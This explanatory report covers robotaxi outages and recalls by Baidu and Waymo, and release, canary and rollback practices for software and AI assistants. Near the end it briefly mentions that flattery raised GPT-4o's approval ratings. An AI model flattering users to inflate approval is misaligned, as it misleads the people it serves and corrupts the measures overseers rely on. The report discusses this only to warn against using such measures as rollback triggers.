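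The police confirmed little publicly. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that they said a system failure had stopped the cars, passengers could get out safely, nobody was hurt, and the cause was under investigation. A traffic officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by the news outlet The Paper.

The more specific explanation, that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers, comes from the press. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, states that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made the cars stop on the spot. It reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped and that several cars behind them ran into them, but it gives no source for the cause. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji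 University, reasons that a communication failure is more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. An automated message in one passenger's car also cited a "network issue".

A lost connection is therefore the best guess, but the fault could have been in a mobile network, Baidu's servers or a new software release. The repair depends on which it was, since rolling back the software would fix a bad release but not an unreliable network.

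The cars stopped for a shared reason, whatever it was. If each of 1,000 cars had a separate 1% chance of breaking down that evening, about ten would stop, and 100 would practically never stop together. But only about a tenth of the fleet is known to have stopped. The other cars may have been parked, or the fault may have affected only part of the fleet.

An industry source told The Paper that the cars probably ran a safety check and stopped on purpose, as the system's designers intended and as Waymo's cars had done in San Francisco. The Chinese site FintecDaily repeats this account in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The comparison is loose, since Waymo describes its cars as waiting for confirmation at intersections. Stopping on purpose is somewhat defensible for a single car that can no longer rely on its sensors, but much less so for a fleet. Traffic can get around one stopped car, but 100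 stopped cars on a city's ring roads also delay the people coming to move them.

Zhu thinks that the cars should have pulled over to the roadside. At least one of them evidently could have done so sooner. Lu Guanggu, a passenger who spoke to Wang, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped, and it left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

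Lu's usual 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His calls to customer service went unanswered while the app showed the trip as still in progress. The automated message came after about half an hour. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. The company offered him that ride and another one free, plus two 20-yuan vouchers.

Another passenger told reporters that the system hung up each time he pressed the emergency button and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily, citing a newspaper, quotes a different passenger who got through on the emergency button within seconds, was told there was a network fault, opened the door and walked away.

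Baidu's customer service also seems to have handled the outage as a series of individual complaints. *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that when City News Service asked about the outage, a representative requested a vehicle number and claimed to know nothing of a wider problem. Staff who deal with one car at a time will struggle to recognise a fault in the whole fleet. A recording stored in each car could play without a network connection and immediately tell passengers why the car has stopped, when to stay belted in and how to get out if necessary.

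Retrieving cars by hand is slow when many stop at once. If each crew needs half an hour per car, ten crews can clear ten cars in 30 minutes, but 100 cars will take them five hours, or longer if the crews are stuck in the jam. No company will keep 100 crews on standby for such an event. The road can be cleared quickly only if most of the cars move themselves out of the way, at walking pace if necessary, using their onboard sensors and software.

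### Four months off the road

On 1 April, Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended rides throughout Wuhan, although customer service had told Wang that operations had resumed. According to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), the authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and called for a safety review of the whole industry. Permits gradually resumed after the review ended in late June, so even companies whose cars had not failed had to wait.

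Apollo Go returned to Wuhan gradually. In early July, residents began filming its cars on the streets again, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August, people could book rides in the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang, all away from the busiest part of the city. A month later, FintecDaily found that passengers in the Economic Development Zone were getting rides, while some in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without any car accepting it.

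Restricting robotaxis to quieter roads reduces the harm a stopped car can do, but it is less useful as a test of the repair because simple roads put little strain on the connection to a server. To test the repair, engineers would have to cut that connection deliberately, first on a closed track and then with a few attended cars on quiet streets, and check whether each car pulls over.

Baidu may have done this, but it has told the public almost nothing. In May, its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors about "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not name the Wuhan outage or its cause (MarketBeat, *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In August, according to a summary of the call by DolphinResearch (*BIDU (Trans)*, 2026), the company referred to "operational adjustments" in some Chinese cities for regulatory reasons and said a systematic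 review had made its system more robust. The robotaxi section of Baidu's November results (Baidu, 2026) covers Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong but not Wuhan.

On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the findings would be made public. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs. The company may have felt unable to comment during the official investigation. Within three days of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had explained how the backlog arose, which let other robotaxi operators start learning from it, but they have had no such explanation from Wuhan.

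After the outage, Apollo Go's driverless rides fell 69%, from 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 to about 1.0 million in the second, although Wuhan was not the only city affected. Baidu told investors that its driverless cars averaged one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres. This is a useful measure of serious crashes, but it leaves out a car that stands still in a fast lane for two hours, unless someone hits it hard enough to set off an airbag.

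China's regulators have since addressed this failure in a mandatory national standard for automated driving. It requires the system in the car to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The final draft was ready on 16 June, and Baidu told investors in August that the standard had been released and that Apollo Go had contributed to its level 4 requirements.

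The requirement applies to both cities. In Wuhan the cars apparently lost their connection, and in San Francisco they had one but nobody at the other end was free. The requirement's effect will depend largely on what inspectors accept as reasonable, since according to the press account the Wuhan cars were already following a strategy when they stopped. Smith's request for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition concerns the same gap. One way to close it would be to require a car to leave the traffic lane whenever its sensors, steering and motor still work and it has somewhere to go.

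## Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, 2026

US law requires vehicle manufacturers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Waymo therefore had less choice about disclosing its faults than Baidu had about explaining why its cars stopped in Wuhan. Waymo filed four reports between May and November 2026. In three of the four cases, it first responded by restricting where its cars could drive.

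### A recall without a workshop

Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates it wirelessly, so a software recall does not involve the usual letters to owners and visits to a garage. The company must still make the legal filing, even if it has already finished the repair. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a case in which Waymo had updated all 1,212 cars that might run into chains and gates by late December 2024, and issued the recall months later.

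When no repair is ready, Waymo first limits what the cars may do, then files the recall report, and later adds the final remedy in an amended report. The public therefore can't tell from a recall alone whether the cars are off the road or whether the fault still exists.

| Filed in 2026 | Vehicles | Fault | State of the repair at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | On faster roads, the car may slow for a flooded lane without stopping | Interim restriction in force, final remedy in development |
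| June | 3,871 | The car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed | Freeway driving restricted, new software on its way |
| November | 4,488 | The car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep going | Freeway rides suspended, remedy in development |
| November | 4,488 | The car may move off after losing sight of an officer who stopped it | Software update already complete |

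In its May and June filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the listed vehicles have the defect, since they all use the faulty software. In a recall over a badly made bolt, the figure might be 1%.

### Floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the flood swept the car away.

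The car detected the water, so the fault lay in how its software responded. On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. The recall filing did not specify a final remedy, and NHTSA replied that Waymo had to describe it in an amended report.

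Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that floodwater in Atlanta held up a handful of Waymos in May, and one of them needed recovery. Waymo paused its service in the city. Every affected car had received the interim restriction a month earlier, but a rule based on flood risk works only if the risk is identified before the car arrives, and a flash flood leaves little time for that. The rule also applied only to faster roads, so it may not have covered the streets where the Atlanta cars got stuck. Pausing service across the whole city was a cruder measure, but it did not depend on predicting which streets would flood.

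### Three rounds of closed lanes

Waymo had offered the public freeway rides in California since November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put in place measures to improve the fleet's awareness of closures.

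The filing gives no end date for that restriction, but on 18 May Waymos were driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, and seven of them drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger who told his fiancée they were going to die when their car sped up in a construction zone that month while police pursued it.

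Waymo found two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. As a hypothetical example of the second, software that rates a merging lorry as very dangerous and driving between cones as only slightly undesirable will steer between the cones to avoid the lorry.

On 16 June Waymo began installing software that recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher among hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the whole driverless fleet had the software by 29 June. (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.)

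Waymos then began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the November filing, eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly used the shoulder to try to get past a traffic break. In a traffic break, Hogan explains, police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on, usually to clear debris or a crash from the road ahead.

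The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended its freeway rides in other states the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV said the latest incidents followed both an earlier restriction and corrective action taken after the May entries. The federal filings support that order of events, because by October every driverless car had been running the June software for three months.

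The June software may still have helped. Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars met before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether entries became rarer. Waymo told Fox Business in May that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Based on that figure, the 13 entries between 11 April and 18 May would be about one in 29,000 encounters. But the figure includes city streets, so the rate for freeway closures alone must be higher, perhaps much higher.

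A short trial would also have been a poor test of the repair. The 13 spring entries fell on only three of 38 days. If such days occurred at random at that rate, the unrepaired software would get through a week without an entry more than half the time. Engineers could instead replay the sensor records of all 13 entries as a regression test, then repeat it with the cones, signs and traffic rearranged, because future closures will differ from the recorded ones.

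Waymo was also slower to act in November than in May, when it restricted freeway driving one day after the seven entries. Three days after the November traffic break, it evidently still had cars on freeways, and three more entered closed lanes that day.

### An officer out of sight

The other November recall concerns intersections where people direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

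The car apparently treated the officer's order as over once it could no longer see the officer, whereas a human driver would assume that the officer was still there and the order still applied. Waymo started sending out a repair in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, 13 days before filing the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

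An earlier fault was similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software late in 2025. NHTSA is now investigating whether that update failed, because most of the recorded violations came after it. A simulation that ends when the car stops would miss both faults, so engineers need to keep it running until the officer waves the car on or the bus retracts its stop arm.

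### When a restriction can work

Restricting the operating domain is much faster than repairing the software. Waymo limited its exposure to floods within a day and to freeway closures within a day of the May entries, while the June software took four weeks to reach its first cars. A restriction also leaves the driving software unchanged, so it is less likely to introduce a new fault.

How much it helps depends on how well the rule fits the fault. Suppose a fault causes λ incidents a month, the rule covers a share *c* of the situations in which it occurs, and the fleet applies the rule correctly with probability *d*. The remaining rate is

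λ(1 − *cd*).

A ban on freeways covers every closed freeway lane, so *c*, the share of dangerous situations the rule covers, is 1. A car can detect from its map and position whether it is about to join a freeway, so *d*, the share of those situations in which the fleet applies the rule correctly, is close to 1. The ban therefore prevents almost all incidents from this fault. If a flood rule covers 80% of the dangerous situations and the fleet applies it correctly 90% of the time (both figures are invented), 28% of the incidents remain.

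The freeway ban works because it is much broader than the fault. A narrower rule, such as "stay out of closed lanes", would preserve most of the service, but it would work only if the software could recognise a closed lane, which it failed to do. The ban also prevents trips that would mostly have gone well, and Engadget notes that losing freeways can change a robotaxi's routes, journey times and fares compared with Lyft and Uber.

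Information from outside the car can make a narrower rule practical. Road agencies know about planned closures in advance, and emergency officials can geofence an incident. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the state may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars ignore the geofence. But a traffic break moves along the road and can form around a car in seconds, before anyone can map it. Hand signals are even harder to anticipate, because an officer may step into any intersection. No restriction short of closing the service would reliably have avoided either situation, so Waymo had to repair the software.

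A restriction also keeps engineers from getting the road experience they need to check a repair. Waymo is therefore continuing freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel, who can take over when a car heads toward a closed lane.

In June, Waymo decided when its cars were ready to return. In California, the DMV will now make that decision, after Waymo gives it evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. An outside check is reasonable because the cars have twice returned and then entered flooded roads or closed lanes again.

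### What the crash record can answer

Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The company responds to critics more broadly by citing its crash record. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Waymo compares its crash rates, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas, using data that follow the crash reports it must send to NHTSA.

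It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human rate would predict (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, and about three serious ones where they would have had 58. Because three is a small count, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance in that count.

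Outside researchers have reached similar results with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, so a direct comparison would be biased against robotaxis. The researchers therefore read 736 accounts of robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met or possibly met that standard.

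On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The difference ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, while Austin had too few miles for a useful comparison. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, partly because nearly half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. The judgements about police reports are subjective and Waymo supplied the mileage, but the agreement between different methods makes the overall finding hard to dismiss.

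Teoh and colleagues warn that a rate below the human average does not make a system "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Their results also do not cover freeways. Waymo had no driverless freeway service during the study, so they excluded freeways from the human figures too. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page also described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets.

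Crash rates, like Baidu's airbag figure, leave out dangerous behaviour that causes no harm. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries, so they add nothing to its crash count, however close the cars came to a road crew. Rare harms also take far more miles to measure than common ones. Human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles on the roads the institute studied, according to its figures. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about one chance in three of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so Waymo's lack of fatal crashes over that distance was weak evidence about deaths, though its evidence about ordinary crashes was strong.

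The crash record is therefore a good reason to let Waymo stay on city streets, where its passengers might otherwise ride with more dangerous human drivers, but not to let it back on freeways before it has shown that its cars can recognise a closed lane.

### Adding cities, road types and riders

Waymo has expanded in stages by city, road type and type of rider. It opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and by November 2026 it was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. It added freeways separately, first driving them with a safety driver, then carrying employees in Phoenix in 2024, and later taking paying customers. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* quotes the company's plan to give access to "a growing number of public riders" from mid-November 2025.

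This separation limited the disruption from the November suspension. Only five of the 15 areas had freeway rides, and all five could fall back on city streets. But millions of miles on Phoenix streets show little about how a car reacts to cones on a Bay Area freeway, so each new road type needs its own test before the next increase.

Regulators also require companies to deploy in stages. Under rules California approved in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for full deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Ordinary cars must drive at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that crashes happen less than once in about 16,700 miles. The human drivers in the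 institute's study had a police-reported crash about once in 246,000 miles. The required mileage is therefore enough to reveal a badly flawed system but too little to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. A car could also complete it without encountering a closed freeway lane.

A deployment stage is also more informative when it changes one thing at a time. On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for both a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. If Waymo introduced the Ojai in a new city and incidents rose, its engineers would have to work out whether the city or the vehicle had caused the increase.

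Fleet growth can also hide progress. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet expanded. A company that halves its failure rate while driving four times as far has twice as many failures, and people who work on the roads will notice that increase rather than the lower rate.

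The same arithmetic applies to a return to freeways. The 11 autumn entries happened over 40 days. At that rate, if entries were independent, the full fleet would need to run for about 11 days without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. A tenth of the fleet would put far fewer vehicles among road crews if the fault persisted, but it would need about 110 days to provide the same evidence. Waymo could shorten the wait by building closures on a test track and sending cars through them every night, with the cones arranged differently each time.

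## Release pipelines and experiments on rollback

Waymo could not fix its freeway problem by rolling back, because vehicles running the earlier software had also entered closed lanes. An operator can roll back if the previous version still works and the operator has kept it ready and knows all of its components. Airbnb planned for rollback when it rebuilt its customer-support assistant.

### How Airbnb replaced its support assistant

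Airbnb's assistant handles millions of conversations a month on a platform that covers 11 languages. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, which the company's engineers published in September 2026, explains that the old version used one large language model both to decide what to do and to write the reply. If a customer saw the wrong booking, engineers could not easily tell which step had failed. In the new version, a large model chooses actions by calling tools that, for example, look up a booking or pass the customer to a person. A smaller model then writes the reply and cannot choose a different action.

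Airbnb introduced the design in two stages. At first the large model made a single decision, using information the existing software had already collected. Later it could also choose what to look up.

Engineers began with a shadow test on real requests and applied fixed launch limits: at most 1% of responses could be bad, at least 90% had to be correct, and 90% had to arrive within ten seconds. On about 1,000 replayed messages, the share of replies that referred to an unavailable action fell from 2.14% to zero. But the writing got worse, as the style score fell from 76.2 to 68.5 and the share of replies with repeated patterns rose from 27.7% to 32.5%. The launch limits covered neither measure, so the decline in writing quality could not stop the release.

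Other limits did change what Airbnb released. One configuration matched the old system's overall accuracy at choosing actions, but its 8% false positives exceeded the 7% limit. Airbnb used a more cautious configuration with 5.5% false positives, although it found only 70.5% of the actions it should have offered, compared with 77.4%. A development version passed the correctness tests but failed a separate check on risky answers, and Airbnb did not extend it to more customers.

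The canary release came next, with an immediate fallback to the old system. When it reached 5% of traffic, 1,346 randomly chosen customers had the new version and 1,328 in a comparison group had the old one. Offers to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% of replies to 2.49%. The rate of actual handovers barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, which suggests that customers who needed a person could still reach one.

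The canary was too small to show whether more customers solved their problems without staff. The estimated gain was 5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to +12). A later comparison with about 139,000 sessions in each group found a gain of about 1.8 points, but this figure counts sessions, so the two are only roughly comparable. A canary of this size can expose a serious deterioration, but managers should not use it to forecast benefits.

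Airbnb then expanded by region and language. The published live results cover English, Spanish and French, while customers who wrote in German, Japanese, Thai and four other languages stayed with an older bot during the experiment. Only 333 messages in the analysis by language were in French, so the evidence for releasing the assistant in French came largely from its results in English and Spanish.

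Airbnb can roll back one component without changing the rest, but some components depend on each other. When Airbnb changes a tool's format, it also updates the large model's prompt and the software that checks the model's requests, and tests the three together. A rollback should therefore revert all three together.

### What a rollback has to restore

Alenezi's rule of restoring every part together matters for a public assistant because a restored model can clash with whatever stays at its newer version:

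| Part left at the newer version | What may go wrong with the restored model |
|---|---|
| System prompt | It follows instructions meant to correct a different model's habits |
| Tools | It sends requests in a format or unit that the tools no longer use |
| Search index | It receives passages that have nothing to do with the question |
| Settings | It answers with the wrong effort, length limit or randomness |
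| Stored user data | It repeats or misreads notes that the withdrawn version saved |

In a hypothetical example, an assistant's model has learned to request refunds in dollars. A new release combines a retrained model with a refund tool that expects cents. The new model is rude, so engineers restore the old one but keep the new tool. When a customer is owed $40, the old model requests "40" and the tool pays out 40 cents. The assistant still tells the customer that the refund is $40, and no error appears.

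A search index can also fail without producing an error. Many assistants convert each help article into a list of numbers and retrieve the articles whose numbers are closest to the question's. If a release replaces the model that produces these numbers and rebuilds the index, the old model's numbers no longer match those in the index. The search still returns the closest matches, but they may be almost random.

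The simplest protection is to give every tested combination a single label and restore by label. This requires storing and maintaining the old index and tools until the new release has proved reliable.

Restoring yesterday's copy of the user data would delete whatever people have added since. If the assistant marks each saved note with the version that wrote it, engineers can instead remove only the notes the withdrawn version wrote. In conversations that are still open, the restored model has the withdrawn version's replies in its input and may continue in the same style, so it is safer to start a new conversation.

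Rollback cannot recall a sent email or undo a payment. If the faulty version cancelled a booking, staff can try to make it again, but someone else may have taken the room. If the system logs each action and the version responsible, staff can at least find out whom to contact. During the canary release, the operator can also hold outgoing messages for ten minutes or require a person to approve payments, so that some mistakes are still reversible when the fault is found.

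### Testing before release compared with rollback after it

An operator can try to stop a bad version before release or reverse it afterwards. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on a simulated two-armed robot learning to put a peg in a hole. Each run had 13 rounds of training, and each round produced a new version of the robot's skills. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its parameters. Four runs gave 12 faults for each of three release policies.

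One policy released every version. Another tested the candidate and the current version on 30 fresh trials each. It released the candidate only if its average reward (a score for progress on the task) was no more than 10% below the current version's. The rollback policy released every version but restored the previous one if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

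| Release policy | Faults stopped or reversed | Average drop in reward when a fault arrived | Undamaged versions rejected or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 of 12 | 14.5% | none |
| Test before release | 12 of 12 | none | 22.5% |
| Roll back after release | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | none |

The perfect score for testing is less impressive because the researchers chose enough noise to push the faults well past the 10% limit. In the tests, the damaged versions scored 16.0% to 36.4% lower. It is more informative that the test also rejected 22.5% of undamaged versions. That share was zero in two runs, and 40% and 50% in the others. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a robot worse, but the experiment could not identify which.

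Rollback caught three faults in each of three runs and none in the fourth. In that run the faults lowered the reward by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all less than the 15% needed to trigger a rollback. The software followed its rule correctly, but the threshold was too high to catch those faults.

When Qin and colleagues later applied the same heavy noise to the final version from each run, the average loss ranged from 17.7% to 27.5%, depending on the version. A 15% threshold is well below the largest of these losses but only slightly below the smallest. The rule fired in 11 of these 12 heavy-noise tests and in none of the 12 without noise. It also never fired for milder noise that caused average losses of up to 12.7%, so an operator who uses this threshold in effect accepts such losses.

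The choice of baseline also affected which faults were caught. The result for the last missed fault was 13.4% below the median of the previous three rounds but 19.2% below their mean, so a rule based on the mean would have caught it. The mean is not a better baseline in general, because one unusually good round can raise it enough to make a normal result look like a failure.

The rollback restored the robot's skills but not the record of each skill's best past result, so later training could compare a skill with a version that was no longer in use.

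These results come from one simulated task and one artificial kind of fault, and the 12 faults occurred in only four runs. *Governed Capability Evolution*, by some of the same authors, reports a broader simulation in which rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases where a version deteriorated after activation. Releasing every upgrade gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. Staged checks eliminated unsafe activations and lowered the success rate to 67.4%. Shadow tests also exposed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed.

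Testing before release is the better default for a public service, because rollback removes a fault only after it has reached someone. Rollback is still necessary for faults the tests do not cover.

### An improved prompt that gave worse answers

A good total score can hide a serious fault, as the bank receptionist's average did. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, published in January 2026, shows how a prompt edit can cause such a fault. Two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each did three sets of 30 tasks under five versions of the prompt. Simple programs checked the answers, for example by looking for a citation and the expected words.

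The results for Qwen under three of the prompts were:

| Tasks passed by Qwen | Basic prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a strict format | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Answering from supplied text, with citations | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Following instructions | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Total | 50 of 90 | 48 of 90 | 65 of 90 |

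The generic rules barely changed the total, but they cut the number of acceptable answers based on supplied text by almost two-thirds. The full prompt raised the total by 15 but lost ten of those answers. An assistant that answers customers from the company's documents would get worse at its main job, so each important function needs its own limit.

The same generic rules raised Llama's score on supplied text from 19 to 22. A prompt that helps one model can harm another, which is a further reason to restore a model together with its own prompt. A version of the prompt written to avoid conflicts with the task still lowered Llama's score from 19 to 16, although a difference of three tasks could be due to chance.

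Both models are much less capable than current ones, and each attempted every task only once per prompt. The checks also cannot establish whether an answer was true. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often prompt edits backfire, but the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to dismiss as noise.

### When the old version is out of date

Rollback works only if the old version is still good. A model that predicts electricity prices or flight delays gradually loses accuracy as the world changes, so returning to an older version may prolong the problem. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, a study from November 2026, tested how software should respond in such cases. It used eight real data streams and five made by adding changes or corruption to real data.

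The proposed policy retrained the model only if a detector had found a change, enough correct answers had arrived to train on, and accuracy had fallen by a set amount. If the policy detected a problem but not all three conditions were met, it alerted a person. A retrained model first received 20% of the inputs, then all of them. The software rolled it back if it performed clearly worse than the old model or if the incoming data looked corrupt.

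The researchers scored each policy by

U = correct predictions − ρ(R + 0.05A + 0.2B),

where R, A and B are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and ρ is the cost of one retraining measured in wrong predictions. They expected their policy to win everywhere, but it did not. When a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, simpler policies that retrained often usually did best. Removing the canary, and with it any chance of rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and left one unchanged.

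The canary rejected many retrained models that would have been worth deploying. It was also slow, because the correct answers arrived 800 inputs late and both canary stages had to wait for them. A full cycle from a change to a new model took about 6,400 inputs, which is too long if another change comes sooner. Rollback did not help enough even on the stream with subtle data corruption, which the researchers had designed to show the value of rollback. On that stream, the proposed policy scored about 8% lower than a policy of retraining whenever the detector fired.

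Caution helped when the penalty for retraining was high. On one stream, the proposed policy beat retraining on detection, retraining on a schedule and never retraining, as long as the penalty for one retraining was equal to that for between about 41 and 1,013 wrong predictions. The range was similar on three other streams.

These scores do not show that public assistants can do without canaries. The formula counts every wrong prediction equally, whereas one abusive reply or wrongly cancelled booking can do much more harm than a slightly wrong forecast. But the study does show that when the new version is a repair, a long canary leaves most users with the fault. A shorter one may then be safer.

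The researchers also examined how long to block retraining after a rollback. With a fixed wait of 5,000 inputs, retraining was still blocked in all 30 runs when a real change arrived. With a wait that ended once the data looked clean, retraining was available in all 30, and accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed wait. The researchers built this data stream after an earlier one had shown no difference, so the result proves only that a fixed wait can hurt.

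### Setting a rollback trigger

A rollback trigger needs a measure of harm, a comparison and a threshold. The measure should not be something that a bad version can improve, as flattery improved GPT-4o's approval ratings. The operator should compare people using the new version with people using the old version during the same hours. Otherwise, a storm that grounds flights and doubles complaints to a travel assistant could cause the rollback of a harmless release.

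Some measures vary widely even when nothing has changed. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) found that running AI agents again used up to 4.98 times as much input text as their recorded sessions at the 95th percentile. Replaying the recorded requests kept this ratio within 1.18. An alarm based on the length or cost of live sessions would therefore need a wide margin, but replay lets engineers look for smaller changes in the serving system.

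The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept and how long it can leave a real fault in service. Imagine an assistant whose old version fails in 2% of conversations. Each hour, the operator compares 1,000 conversations from the canary with 1,000 from the old version. If the versions are equally good, the difference between their failure rates still varies by chance, with a standard error of

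√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.63 percentage points.

A threshold of about 1.0 point gives a false alarm in 5% of hourly checks. With 24 checks a day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. To bring the daily chance down to 5%, the operator can divide the 5% among the 24 checks, which gives each check a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. That rate requires a threshold of 1.8 points.

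| Canary's failure rate must be higher by | Chance of a false alarm in 24 hours | Average time to catch a fault that doubles the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 71% | 1.1 hours |
| 1.8 points | 5% | 1.7 hours |

The doubled failure rate causes 20 extra failures an hour in the canary. The stricter threshold therefore leads to about 11 more failed conversations, a small increase given how many needless rollbacks it avoids. If outcomes such as complaints take a day to arrive, both times grow by a day.

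Smaller faults take more data to detect. A fault that raised the failure rate from 2% to 2.5% would get past all 24 hourly checks more than half the time. One extra check on the whole day's 24,000 conversations from each version would catch it about 97% of the time. The operator could give half of the 5% allowance to this daily check, which would raise the hourly threshold only to 1.9 points.

Teams often retest all the data collected so far instead of each hour's batch. Because these checks share data, false alarms build up more slowly, but ten checks with an ordinary two-sided 5% test still produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* acknowledges that its own rollback rule has this weakness and names sequential tests as the remedy. These tests use thresholds that keep the total false-alarm rate at the chosen level across all planned checks or, in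 some versions, however often the team checks.

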